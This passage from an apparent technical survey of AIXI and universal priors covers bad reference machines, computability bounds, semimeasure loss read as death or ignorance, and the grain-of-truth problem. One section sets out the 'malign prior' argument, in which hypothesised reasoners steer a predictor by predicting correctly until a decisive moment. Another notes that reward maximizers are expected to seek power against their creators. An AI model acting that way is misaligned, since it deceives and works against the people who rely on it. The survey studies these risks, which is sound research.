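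The choice of machine can still change the probability of a single string enormously. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example in which s is a string of one million coin flips. An ordinary universal machine, U_nice, gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second universal machine, U_bad, prints s if its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, it runs the rest on U_nice. U_bad gives s a probability above 1/2, so a predictor based on it initially favors s. The first bit that differs from s rules s out, and the two machines then lead to identical predictions because the factor of 1/2 for the leading 1 cancels out.

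An agent can have an equally strange hypothesis about an action it never takes. In that case, no observation eliminates it.

### The dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* turns this possibility into a theorem. Choose any computable policy as the agent's routine and any universal environment mixture ξ. Let ν be an environment that produces percepts exactly as ξ does while the agent follows the routine, but gives reward 0 forever once it departs. The new mixture is

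ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Because ξ′ contains ξ, it still gives every computable environment some weight, and so it is as universal as ξ.

While the agent follows the routine, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes. Its observations therefore never change the posterior probability of ν, which stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.999 for ε = 0.001.

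Suppose the routine is worth 0.1, and a different action would in fact give reward 1 at every step. Following the routine is worth 0.1 under both hypotheses. Departing from it is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001

The agent therefore never departs from the routine, even though a single departure followed by any positive reward would refute ν. Under ordinary priors AIXI stops exploring after some disappointing attempts, but here it may not explore at all. It has a reason to try something else only if the routine's expected value falls to about 0.001.

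The machine that produces this prior can run any program of the original machine with ten extra bits, since 2^(−10) is about 0.001. Those ten bits raise the bound on a predictor's total error by at most 3.5, but they can permanently reduce the agent's reward by nine-tenths.

In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the routine might get two out of every three bits wrong. AIXI's average reward is then 1/3 per step, less than the 1/2 it would get by guessing at random. An agent that plans only one step ahead avoids this failure. Once it has learned that the routine's next guess will be wrong, it expects no reward from that guess and loses nothing by making the other one. For longer horizons, Leike and Hutter prove that for every computable policy and every margin, however small, there is a machine on which AIXI's value stays within that margin of the policy's value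 in every environment.

### The indifference prior and the Gödel prior

The indifference prior applies to an agent that lives for m steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The prior uses a modified universal machine, which reads the first m bits of its program as a mask and switches the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1. It then runs the rest of the program on the original machine with the altered actions. The universal mixture is defined by random programs, so the mask is a series of fair coin flips, and the altered actions are equally random whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same value, and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The modified machine is artificial. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the argument fails if the agent lives longer than m steps.

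Leike later added the Gödel prior, which disables AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXItl considers programs of at most l bits that output each action with an estimate of the value they will achieve. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate this value. At each time step, it runs these programs for at most t steps of computation and takes the action from the program with the highest estimate.

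Leike's machine spends k steps of computation looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, before it answers at step k. If it found one, it would output a claimed value of 2, although no value can exceed 1. So a proof that some program never claims too high a value would also prove that Peano arithmetic is free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then no program passes the test, and AIXItl has nothing to run, however much time and memory it has.

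Since the search never finds a contradiction, Leike's machine computes the same function as the original and needs no extra bits to imitate it. AIXI's own prior is unchanged. Only the proof search fails, because it depends on how the machine is written as well as what it computes.

Leike and Hutter designed all these machines to make AIXI behave badly. They did not show that it behaves badly with an ordinary programming language, but no theorem shows that it behaves well with one.

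### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg–Hutter intelligence of a policy π is its average value over all the environments in the mixture, with simpler ones weighted more:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π in ν), summed over all environments ν

This sum is the value of π in ξ, which AIXI maximizes by definition. AIXI therefore gets the highest possible score if the same machine defines both the agent and the measure.

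AIXI can score near the minimum if one machine defines the agent and a different one defines the measure. One can construct an environment that gives reward 0 forever after the first action AIXI would choose, and reward 1 forever after any other first action. A new measure can then give this environment a weight of 0.999 and the old mixture a weight of 0.001. AIXI scores at most 0.001 on it, and any policy that begins differently scores at least 0.999. The new measure is formally as good as the old one, but an agent's score on it depends almost entirely on the first action.

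One can also keep the measure fixed and change AIXI's machine. The dogmatic prior can then make AIXI follow a policy that scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. For a suitable choice of measure, the policy of doing nothing scores almost the maximum.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition doesn't weight environments, so it doesn't depend on the reference machine. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is.

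If another policy did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one, the two policies would have to choose different actions after some shared history. Some environment reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to contain a finite history and one action.

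AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is an agent that does nothing, and AIXI is maximally intelligent only when intelligence is measured using its own prior. Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence and that no nontrivial, prior-independent proof of its optimality remains.

### The search for a natural machine

One remedy would be to rule out unnatural machines, but the theory treats all universal machines alike, so ruling some out requires a criterion for which ones are unnatural. Müller's 2010 proposal starts from an example in which U_bad can imitate U_nice with one extra bit, but U_nice needs the million bits of s to imitate U_bad. Perhaps unnatural machines are those that take many bits to imitate.

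Müller made this precise with a random walk. After reading one random bit, a universal machine behaves like a machine that has received no input, which may be a different universal machine. Reading further bits leads from one machine to the next. Müller proved that this walk has no stable long-run frequencies, which would have given every machine a weight that did not depend on the starting point. The set of all machines contains an endless chain in which each machine leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk may enter the chain and never come back. He compares these machines to a computer virus, because each imitates many slightly altered copies of itself.

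The frequencies do exist for some restricted sets of machines, but then one has to choose the set. If one set works, renaming all its machines' outputs by a computable rule, for instance by exchanging s with a string of a million zeros, gives another set that works equally well. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will meet this ambiguity, because the choice between such sets amounts to a choice of names for the things that strings describe.

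A more modest idea is to choose a trusted machine and accept only machines that have a short interpreter on it and on which it has a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the trusted machine. The requirement also excludes too little, because the dogmatic machine can meet it. The interpreter in one direction takes ten bits, and the interpreter in the other has to describe the original machine, the routine and ε. A routine such as "always do nothing" is very short.

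*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests thinking about codes instead of reference machines. Two universal machines compute the same function if they use the same code for the machines they simulate, so choosing a reference machine is equivalent to choosing a code. It is easier to argue that a code is natural than that a machine is, but this does not settle which code to use.

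### Correcting a prior by training

Another approach is to accept an arbitrary machine and correct its biases through experience. Wyeth asks whether a good training curriculum could overcome the initial differences between machines, and when a short sequence of observations brings the universal distribution of one machine close to that of another. Both questions are open. In Müller's example, observing a single bit is enough to bring the distributions close if that bit differs from s.

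Agents are harder to correct. Nothing an agent observes while following the routine can weaken a dogmatic prior, because ν and ξ agree about all such observations. A trainer would have to force the agent to depart from the routine and then reward it, or make the routine so unrewarding that the agent tries something else. Either could refute ν, but a different prior might predict disaster only for departures made after training ends, so no fixed curriculum can correct every machine.

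Agents with added exploration, such as BayesExp, have guarantees that hold for every reference machine, but only in the limit, and exploring can lead the agent into traps.

### The argument that the universal distribution is malign

A dogmatic prior requires a machine that someone designed badly. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that even with an ordinary machine, the universal distribution may be "malign", meaning that some of its most heavily weighted hypotheses contain reasoners who shape its predictions for their own ends. The argument has four steps:

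1. Some short programs simulate a whole universe with simple laws and print the data found at some location in it.
2. Intelligent life evolves in some of these universes, and some of it wants to influence other universes.
3. These reasoners work out who elsewhere bases important decisions on the universal distribution, and which data they feed into it.
4. They arrange for an easily described location in their own universe to contain the same data up to a decisive moment, followed by whatever continuation serves their purposes.

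Anyone who applies the universal distribution to such data will find that the predictions from the reasoners' universe have all been correct so far. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* quotes Christiano's account of how the reasoners would choose their targets. They would sample civilizations, find the inputs on which those civilizations use Solomonoff's method, and favor inputs for which the reasoners' own universe has a high prior probability and a corrupted prediction would be valuable to the reasoners.

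The strength of the argument depends on how many bits each hypothesis needs. The true hypothesis has to specify the laws of physics and then the location of one camera. Suppose, for illustration, that the laws take 400 bits and the camera's location takes 300. The rival hypothesis might need 400 bits for its own laws, 50 for a conspicuous location, and 20 to pick out this data stream among a million that the reasoners imitate. It would then be 230 bits shorter than the true hypothesis and have 2^230 times its weight.

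The response is that malign hypotheses do not make up most of the universal distribution. One reason for doubt is that a program could take the same shortcut without any reasoners. It could simulate our universe and look for data that someone is using to make an important prediction. If that description takes 60 bits, the honest hypothesis is 460 bits long, which is shorter than the malign one's 470. Defenders of the argument expect this description to take more bits than giving reasoners a location they can control. Nobody has written out either program, so the lengths are unknown.

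*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, raises a different objection. The universal distribution is incomputable, so reasoners inside a computable universe cannot run it or simulate the people who use it. The argument therefore requires that understanding the distribution well enough to control it takes less computational power than using it. A participant in the discussion replied that such gaps are very common, since algorithms that solve the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. For example, someone who cannot run a perfect chess program can still predict that it will deliver an available checkmate.

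Wyeth long rejected the argument for another reason. If the universal distribution gives serious weight to being in a simulation, perhaps we should too, and then nobody has attacked it. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) partly withdraws this objection. People who make predictions know that they are part of the universe they are predicting, but Solomonoff's method does not assume this. As far as the method specifies, the data could as easily come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so it needs extra bits to encode that they come from a robot's sensors. Reasoners who are interested only in decision-makers already have most of that information. The universal distribution may therefore give the simulation hypothesis more weight than it should, because it does not assume, as we do, that the predictor is part of the universe.

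Wyeth still lists many conditions. The reasoners' universe must have simple laws and produce intelligent life early, because specifying a very late time takes more bits. Its inhabitants must care about other universes, have a lot of computing power, and perhaps coordinate with reasoners elsewhere who have different goals. The people they target must live in a computable universe and be able to guess what the reasoners want.

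In a version of the argument that Wyeth discusses, Wei Dai imagines a trillion simulations of our planet. Wyeth denies that these carry a trillion times the weight of one, because singling out one of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which reduces the weight of each by a factor of a trillion.

The simulation hypothesis also loses weight whenever a likely moment for intervention passes without one. A moment is likely only if it has a short description, and such moments become rare over time because fewer than 1,024 moments have a description shorter than ten bits. Wyeth expects the agent to learn eventually that nobody is going to intervene, but concedes that this could take many years. Dai replies that the reasoners could keep restarting their simulations from a copy that nobody has interfered with, which would prevent the agent from ruling out the hypothesis.

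In the comments on Wyeth's post, the dispute turned to Solomonoff's error bound. One commenter proposed a computable substitute that gives equal weight to all programs up to a certain length and running time. Its total error relative to any efficient predictor in that set is bounded by that predictor's complexity, so the commenter saw no reason to fear it. Another answered that the bound limits the total error but not its timing. A program with aims of its own could predict perfectly for years, then make one false prediction when it matters most and stay well within the bound. The time limit might even increase this risk, because it excludes exact simulations of our universe and so favors programs that are themselves efficient predictors, possibly with goals. The first commenter replied that most of science also works with efficient approximations, and they did not reach agreement.

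The objection about timing is correct, since Solomonoff's theorem doesn't determine which steps have the large errors. But whether the universal distribution contains hypotheses that would exploit this and have enough weight to succeed is still conjecture. Wyeth guesses that the distribution is probably not malign in practice, and that the argument may not apply to real robots at all, since they would have to use an approximation.

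## Incomputability and missing probability since 2015

An agent built on AIXI's design would have to approximate AIXI, so it matters whether AIXI is at least limit-computable. In 2015 Leike and Hutter worked out how far AIXI is from being computable. Much of the difficulty they found comes from semimeasure loss, the probability that is missing because some programs stop producing output. Researchers still disagree about how an agent should treat this missing probability.

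### Counting "for all" and "there exists"

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts questions by what Hadzilacos (2025), in *The arithmetic hierarchy*, calls their degree of uncomputability. Take three questions about a program p:

- Does p halt? It does if there exists a number k such that p halts within k steps.
- Does p run forever? It does if, for all k, p is still running after k steps.
- Does p halt on every input? It does if, for all inputs n, there exists a k such that p halts on n within k steps.

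A computer can check the last part of each condition by running p for k steps. The quantifiers before that part determine the class. A question with a single "there exists" is in Σ₁, and one with a single "for all" is in Π₁. "For all … there exists" gives Π₂, "there exists … for all" gives Σ₂, and each further alternation raises the number by one. The class Δₙ contains the questions that can be written in both Σₙ and Πₙ form.

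A program can decide any question in Δ₁ by searching for a proof of "yes" and a proof of "no" side by side until it finds one. The questions in Δ₂ are the limit-computable ones, for which a program's successive guesses settle on the right answer. One example is whether a given program p halts. A program can guess "no" and switch to "yes" if p halts. It changes its guess at most once, but there is no general way to tell whether a "no" is final. Whether p halts on every input is not in Δ₂. The questions in Δ₃ are those for which a program's guesses settle on the right answer if it can also consult an oracle that answers every question about halting.

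A task is Σ₁-hard if solving it would answer every Σ₁ question, including whether any given program halts. Π₂-hardness is defined the same way for Π₂ questions. For a real-valued function f, *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) classifies the question of whether f(x) > q for a given fraction q. The universal distribution M is in Σ₁, because M(x) > q exactly when some stage of its approximation from below exceeds q.

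### Prediction

Each of M's predictions is a ratio of two of its values. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017; journal version 2018), Leike and Hutter prove that such ratios are in Δ₂ but that no program can approximate them from below. They credit the short proof to Sterkenburg. If a program could do this, it could be used to build a sequence in rounds, each time searching for a continuation after which M gives 0 a probability above 1/2, adding that continuation, and then adding a 1. The search always succeeds, because after enough zeros M gives another zero a probability above 1/2. The sequence is computable, so by Solomonoff's theorem M's probability for the correct next bit must tend to 1. But that probability is below 1/2 each time a round adds its final 1, which happens infinitely often, so there is a contradiction.

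A possible way to remove the missing probability is to drop every program that eventually stops printing, but Leike and Hutter show that this can make prediction harder. Their proof uses a program pₙ for each n. One can picture pₙ as printing a string that identifies n, then running the nth program on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and printing another 0 each time that program halts. So pₙ prints forever exactly when the nth program halts on every input. Suppose we drop the programs that stop printing, on a suitably designed reference machine. If pₙ prints forever, the string that identifies n then has 2^(−n−2) more weight than the same string with every bit flipped. Otherwise the two weights are equal. A program whose guesses converged to these weights would therefore also settle, in the limit, whether the nth program halts on every input. This is a Π₂ question that no program can answer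 in the limit for every n. Nobody has shown whether the same holds for every reference machine.

### Ties between actions

The task is easier for an agent that knows its environment and knows that the environment never stops responding. If the environment and the discount are computable, a program can plan up to the effective horizon and compute an ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose value is within any chosen margin ε of the best.

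No program can stay within 1/9 of AIXI's optimal value on every reference machine. Leike and Hutter construct a universal mixture that, after rescaling, puts 1/5 of its weight on the ordinary mixture and 4/5 on an environment that behaves the same way until the agent sees a signal encoding a number n. After the signal, one button in this environment gives reward 1/2 forever. The other gives reward 1 forever if the nth program halts, and otherwise the environment never responds again. The posterior weights stay at 4/5 and 1/5 because the two hypotheses agree until the signal. If the program halts, the second button is worth at least 0.8 and the first at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If it doesn't halt, the first is worth at least 0.4 and the second at most 0.2. Any policy within 1/9 of the optimal value must therefore press the better button, which solves the halting problem.

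Exact AIXI is incomputable on every machine. Suppose a program computed AIXI's policy. As in Lattimore and Hutter's argument against computable policies, an environment could give reward 0 until the agent departs from the policy, and 1 forever after. If this environment has a prior weight of 0.001, the expected value of departing is always at least 0.001. But AIXI learns to predict the zero rewards on its own path, so the expected value of staying on it eventually falls below 0.001. AIXI would then depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

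Computing in the limit can find approximately optimal actions, but it may not find exactly optimal ones. If rewards are never negative, the best achievable value after each action is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to it. When two actions differ in value, their guesses eventually separate, so the program settles on the better action. If both are worth exactly 0.5, the guesses may keep overtaking each other, and the recommended action may never settle.

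Leike and Hutter use ties of this kind to construct a hard problem. They mix environments numbered by i, each with half the weight of the one before. After a signal that encodes n, the second button gives reward 1 forever in every environment. The first button gives reward 1 forever in environment i if the nth program halts on input i, and otherwise the environment produces no further output. The two buttons have equal value only if the program halts on every input. If the agent breaks ties in favor of the first button, its choice decides a Π₂ question, so no program can compute its policy even in the limit. If the program fails to halt only on input 40, the first button is worse by about one part in two trillion. For an agent that tolerates a loss of that size, a program can keep its current recommendation until another action leads by more than a small margin. It will then change its recommendation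 only finitely many times.

ε-optimal AIXI is therefore limit-computable, and this holds even if ε shrinks toward zero at any computable rate. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit-computable to be of any use, because no ordinary program can approach anything higher in the hierarchy. They also construct a limit-computable version of BayesExp, the agent that adds phases of exploration to AIXI, and prove that it keeps its weak asymptotic optimality for suitable discounts. Exploring for the long-run guarantee therefore costs nothing in this hierarchy.

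Limit-computability is still a weak form of approximation, because it gives no bound on the error after any amount of computation. The result shows that better and better approximations of AIXI exist in principle, but not how good one is on any actual computer.

### Rewards before an early end

The limit-computable version of AIXI depends on a change to the definition of value. Hutter's 2005 book used what Leike and Hutter call the iterative value. They replaced it with the recursive value:

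- recursive: V = (1/Γₜ) · Σ(k ≥ t) Σ(eₜ…eₖ) γₖrₖ · ν(eₜ…eₖ)
- iterative: V = (1/Γₜ) · lim(m → ∞) Σ(eₜ…eₘ) [γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ] · ν(eₜ…eₘ)

Here ν(eₜ…eₖ) is the probability of the percepts up to step k, given the history and the agent's actions. The recursive value multiplies each reward by the probability that the agent gets far enough to receive it. The iterative value multiplies the total reward by the probability that the environment is still responding at step m, and then lets m grow without limit. If ν is a probability measure, the two are equal.

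The recursive and iterative values can differ greatly when probability is missing. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 at every step but has a 1 percent chance of ending at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its recursive value is about 0.91. Its iterative value is 0, because the probability of lasting m steps, 0.99^m, tends to zero as m grows. The iterative value counts only rewards in futures that never end. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a tiny reward and the environment continues forever without further reward. The iterative agent chooses the second action. Hutter's formula for a lifetime of m steps has the same form, since it multiplies the sum of rewards by the weight of programs that keep producing output up to step m.

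The iterative value is also harder to compute. With nonnegative rewards, looking further ahead can only raise the recursive sum, so a program can approximate its numerator from below. The iterative sum, however, can rise when new rewards come in and fall when probability disappears. Leike and Hutter use this in an environment where one button gives a reward of 1/2 forever and another gives a reward of 1 for as long as a certain program keeps halting on one input after another. The iterative agent values the second button at 1 if the rewards never stop and at 0 if they stop after a billion steps, so it has to know whether the program halts on every input, even if it is allowed small losses.

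| Policy | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal in a known computable environment that never ends | Δ₂ | none stated |
| ε-optimal in such an environment | computable | none needed |
| Optimal in a known semicomputable environment | Δ₃ | Π₂-hard for some environment |
| AIXI, recursive value | Δ₃ | incomputable on every machine, Σ₁-hard on some |
| ε-optimal AIXI, recursive value | Δ₂ | Σ₁-hard on some machine |
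| AIXI, iterative value | Δ₄ | Π₂-hard on some machine |
| ε-optimal AIXI, iterative value | Δ₃ | Π₂-hard on some machine |

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not limit-computable only for the iterative value, on a specially designed machine, though they summarize their results without these conditions. With the recursive value, their bounds place AIXI between Σ₁-hard and Δ₃. This doesn't rule out limit-computability, because a limit-computable policy can be Σ₁-hard. The proof about ties concerns an agent planning in one constructed environment, not AIXI's own mixture. If exact ties came up after only finitely many histories, a program could store how to break them, and AIXI with the recursive value would be limit-computable. For iterative AIXI, Leike and Hutter leave open whether some mixture produces infinitely many ties and whether some mixture produces only finitely many.

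Deciding whether a real number f(x) is greater than q can be harder than approximating f(x), because if the two are equal, better approximations never settle the comparison. This subtlety affects Leike and Hutter's definitions, and they note that their results also hold under a slightly different definition of computability. In June 2026 Wyeth announced *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, an introduction written with Hutter that covers functions with real inputs as well as real outputs. These functions arise because computing AIXI's value requires adding and multiplying probabilities that are themselves incomputable. For real inputs, Wyeth and Hutter needed an extra assumption of extensionality, which normally means that a function's output depends on the input number and not on the approximations used to describe it. Wyeth is not sure that the assumption is necessary, and concedes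 that AIXI usually doesn't require the full theory, because operations such as addition are low in the hierarchy.

### Missing probability as death

Under the recursive value, a program that stops responding counts as giving reward 0 from then on. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the semimeasure loss in AIXI's model as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes value, this is equivalent to adding a death state that the agent can never leave and that always gives reward 0.

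Whether the agent avoids death therefore depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 at every step and can press a button that ends the environment after the next reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next step carries a tenth of the total weight. Carrying on is worth 0.5 and pressing the button is worth 0.05, so the agent does not press it.

Subtracting 1 from every reward changes no decision in an environment that never ends, because it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. But in this example, it makes carrying on worth −0.5 and pressing the button worth −0.05, so the agent presses the button. Death still counts as 0, which was the worst possible reward before the subtraction and is now the best. Even an agent that received 0.99 at every step would now receive −0.01 and prefer death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ,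 the agent that knows its environment, seeks death when its rewards range from −1 to 0.

For AIXI itself, the equivalence is not enough to justify interpreting semimeasure loss as a chance of death. A program can stop producing output because it has entered an endless loop, which need not correspond to any danger in the world it describes. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say they know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. If a program describes a robot's surroundings accurately, it may well output a long run of zero rewards after an anvil falls on the robot, instead of stopping.

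### Missing probability as ignorance

Missing probability can mislead even an agent that receives no rewards. Leike and Hutter describe an entropy-seeking agent, which chooses the action whose results it finds hardest to predict. It considers two environments equally likely. One action produces, with probability 0.1, a percept that reveals which environment is real. The other produces the same uninformative percept in both environments, with probability 0.5. The agent's formula gives the first action 0.43 bits and the second 0.5, so the agent takes the second and learns nothing. The formula counts uncertainty about whether a percept will appear at all as if it were information about the environment. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one before applying the formula gives the first action 1 bit and the second 0.

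Wyeth and Hutter instead treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, which contains every way of distributing the missing probability over the possible continuations. If ν assigns probability 0.5 to 0 and 0.3 to 1, the true probability of 0 may be anything from 0.5 to 0.7.

An agent with a credal set needs a rule for comparing actions. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. For a nonnegative utility u, it adds up, over all levels b, the probability that u is at least b:

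∮ u dν = ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, for b from 0 upward

Suppose three outcomes are possible. They are worth 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and ν gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so 0.2 is missing. The agent is certain to get at least 0.2, because no outcome is worse. It has a probability of 0.7 of getting at least 0.5, and of 0.4 of getting 1. The integral is therefore

0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.61

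This equals the ordinary expected value if all the missing probability goes to the worst outcome. Treating the missing probability as death with value 0 gives 0.57, and rescaling the known probabilities gives about 0.71. In general, the Choquet integral is the lowest expected value over the credal set, so an agent that maximizes it plans for the worst case in that set. Infra-Bayesian agents follow a similar rule, although Wyeth, in *AIXI with general utility functions*, calls this work much shallower than infra-Bayesianism.

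Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals the recursive value if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. Under these conditions, the worst outcome after a program stops producing output is a reward of 0 forever, which is also what the death reading assigns. One can therefore use the recursive value without accepting the death reading.

The two readings give different results when 0 is not the worst reward. In the example with the button and the shifted rewards, the worst continuation after the end gives a reward of −1 forever. Pressing the button is then worth −0.05 − 0.9 = −0.95, while carrying on is still worth −0.5, so the agent doesn't press it. Subtracting a constant from all rewards never changes this agent's preferences, because it lowers the worst case by the same amount as everything else.

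This does not always make the agent more careful. Wyeth and Hutter describe a perilous environment in which action 1 pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 half the time and otherwise ends the environment. Step t has weight 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. On the death reading, always choosing action 2 is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

so the agent avoids the risk. But the only possible rewards here are 1 and 2. An agent that assumes the worst possible continuation still expects at least 1 per step after the end, and values action 2 at 1 + 1/3, or about 1.33. It therefore prefers the risky policy. If the missing probability really is a chance of destruction, this is a serious mistake, and the designer would have to include a reward of 0 to prevent it.

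### Goals other than reward

Wyeth and Hutter introduced the integral so that AIXI could pursue goals other than reward. They expect that an agent that maximizes a reward signal will seek power, even at its creators' expense, no matter what rewards the creators choose. They therefore replace the discounted sum of rewards with a utility function that assigns a number to each whole history. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents are special cases of agents with such utility functions.

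If the missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, the utility function must also assign a utility to each finite history, in case the environment ends there. A designer can then make an early end good after some histories and bad after others, and not all such preferences can be written as Choquet integrals.

Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous so that an optimal policy exists. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of a history determines the history's utility to any desired accuracy. Discounted rewards have this property. Without it, there may be no optimal policy because the agent can always gain by waiting one more step, as in Hutter's example of an agent that never takes its holiday.

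The ignorance reading also gives better computability. If the utility function is continuous, nonnegative and lower semicomputable, a program can approximate the optimal Choquet value from below. This is possible because the Choquet value is pessimistic about missing probability. Suppose a program approximating ν has accounted for 80 percent of the probability and put the other 20 percent on the worst continuation. If further computation moves some of that 20 percent to a different continuation, the value cannot fall. On the death reading with negative rewards, accounting for more of the probability lowers the value, because continuing is worse than ending, so a program generally cannot approximate the value from below.

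Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the gain is smaller than it looks, because ε-optimal AIXI needs only a limit-computable value and so was already limit-computable in the standard case. Approximation from below can help prove that the computable agent AIXItl converges. It often becomes impossible once the agent updates on its history, although a policy that was optimal at the start remains optimal with probability 1. Wyeth points out that the paper doesn't offer a utility function that would be safe and useful. Ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether rescaling the probabilities in some way would be better justified.

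### A mixture with nothing missing

A third option is to use only hypotheses that never stop producing output. The obvious candidate is a mixture of all computable probability measures. No program can pick these measures out of a list of all programs, and Hutter and Muchnik had conjectured that such a mixture is not limit-computable. In August 2026 Wyeth published a construction, developed with Hutter and Aram Ebtekar, that refutes this conjecture. It repairs the programs that fail to compute a measure instead of filtering them out.

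1. Treat every program T as if it computed a measure. Given a string x and a required precision, T should output a short interval that contains the probability of x.
2. Arrange all pairs of strings and precisions in one fixed order. At stage s, ask T these questions in order, and allow it s steps of computation. Stop at the first question that it doesn't answer in time.
3. Check that the intervals obtained so far have the right lengths, shrink as the precision increases, and are consistent with some probability measure. At the first violation, ignore everything from that point on.
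4. Choose one measure that satisfies the finitely many remaining constraints, by a fixed rule that gives as much probability as possible to the strings that come first in alphabetical order. With no constraints, this is the measure that produces zeros forever.
5. Let s grow, and call the limiting measure μ_T. Add up the measures μ_T for all programs, with positive limit-computable weights that sum to exactly 1.

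If T computes a measure, it eventually returns an answer to every question, and μ_T is that measure. If T gets stuck or its answers are inconsistent, μ_T has to satisfy only finitely many constraints. A program can have these constraints built in, so μ_T is computable in this case too. For example, if T describes a fair coin for two tosses and then gets stuck, μ_T makes the first two bits roughly fair and the rest zeros. No program can determine in general which case applies to T, so given T, a program can find μ_T only in the limit.

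The second step must keep its fixed order because, if the procedure skipped unanswered questions, a defective program could add infinitely many constraints without ever determining a computable measure.

The new mixture dominates every computable measure, so Solomonoff's error bound applies to it, with the logarithm of the inverse weight in place of the complexity. Its predictions are limit-computable, like those of M. It is a true probability measure, so there is no missing probability to interpret. If the construction carries over to environments that respond to actions, the iterative and recursive values will coincide, and shifting all rewards will not make the agent suicidal. A designer who wants the agent to take death into account would have to rely on hypotheses that describe death explicitly. Unlike M, a mixture of this kind can also converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but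 Wyeth has not checked in detail that the algorithm works with the weights used in the convergence proof.

The main drawback is that the new mixture does not dominate M. On some infinite sequences, its log loss exceeds M's by more than any fixed number of bits. Also, a program can approximate M from below but can only approach the new mixture in the limit. Proofs that use approximation from below, such as the proof that normalized M learns computable rules for selected bits, therefore don't automatically carry over to the new mixture.

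Wyeth argues that the construction weakens the case for M as the unique natural choice. The argument is strong for prediction, because a predictor uses conditional probabilities, which are only limit-computable for both mixtures. Being able to approximate M from below is therefore of little practical help. However, M covers a larger class of hypotheses and has a simpler definition, as the output of a universal machine fed with coin flips. Both mixtures depend on the reference machine, but the new one also depends on the order of the questions and the rule for repairing defective programs. Wyeth's rule gives extra weight to sequences that end in zeros, a bias that data can correct for a predictor but not always for an agent.

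## Agents that can model their equals, since 2015

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about each other while playing a game that repeats forever. Each player knows its own payoffs and sees what the others do. It starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes's rule, and plays a best response to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player initially gives the others' true strategies positive probability, their play eventually gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only its own. This positive probability is the grain of truth that gives Hutter's open problem its name.

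The condition is hard to meet because the true strategies are best responses to beliefs, so the class of strategies must contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For each step t, the class contains a strategy that cooperates until step t, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. It also contains a strategy that defects only if the other player does so first. A player who expects to meet one of these strategies does best to cooperate until a defection seems near, then defect first and never stop. This strategy is also in the class, so the condition holds.

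The example no longer works if we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. A player who defected first may then do best to try cooperating again, in case the other is playing tit for tat, but no strategy in the enlarged class does this. Using the class of all strategies doesn't help either. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) points out that this class is uncountable, so no useful prior covers it. At the other extreme, a class that contains only the strategies of one equilibrium meets the condition but leaves the players nothing to learn.

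### Why two AIXIs cannot model each other

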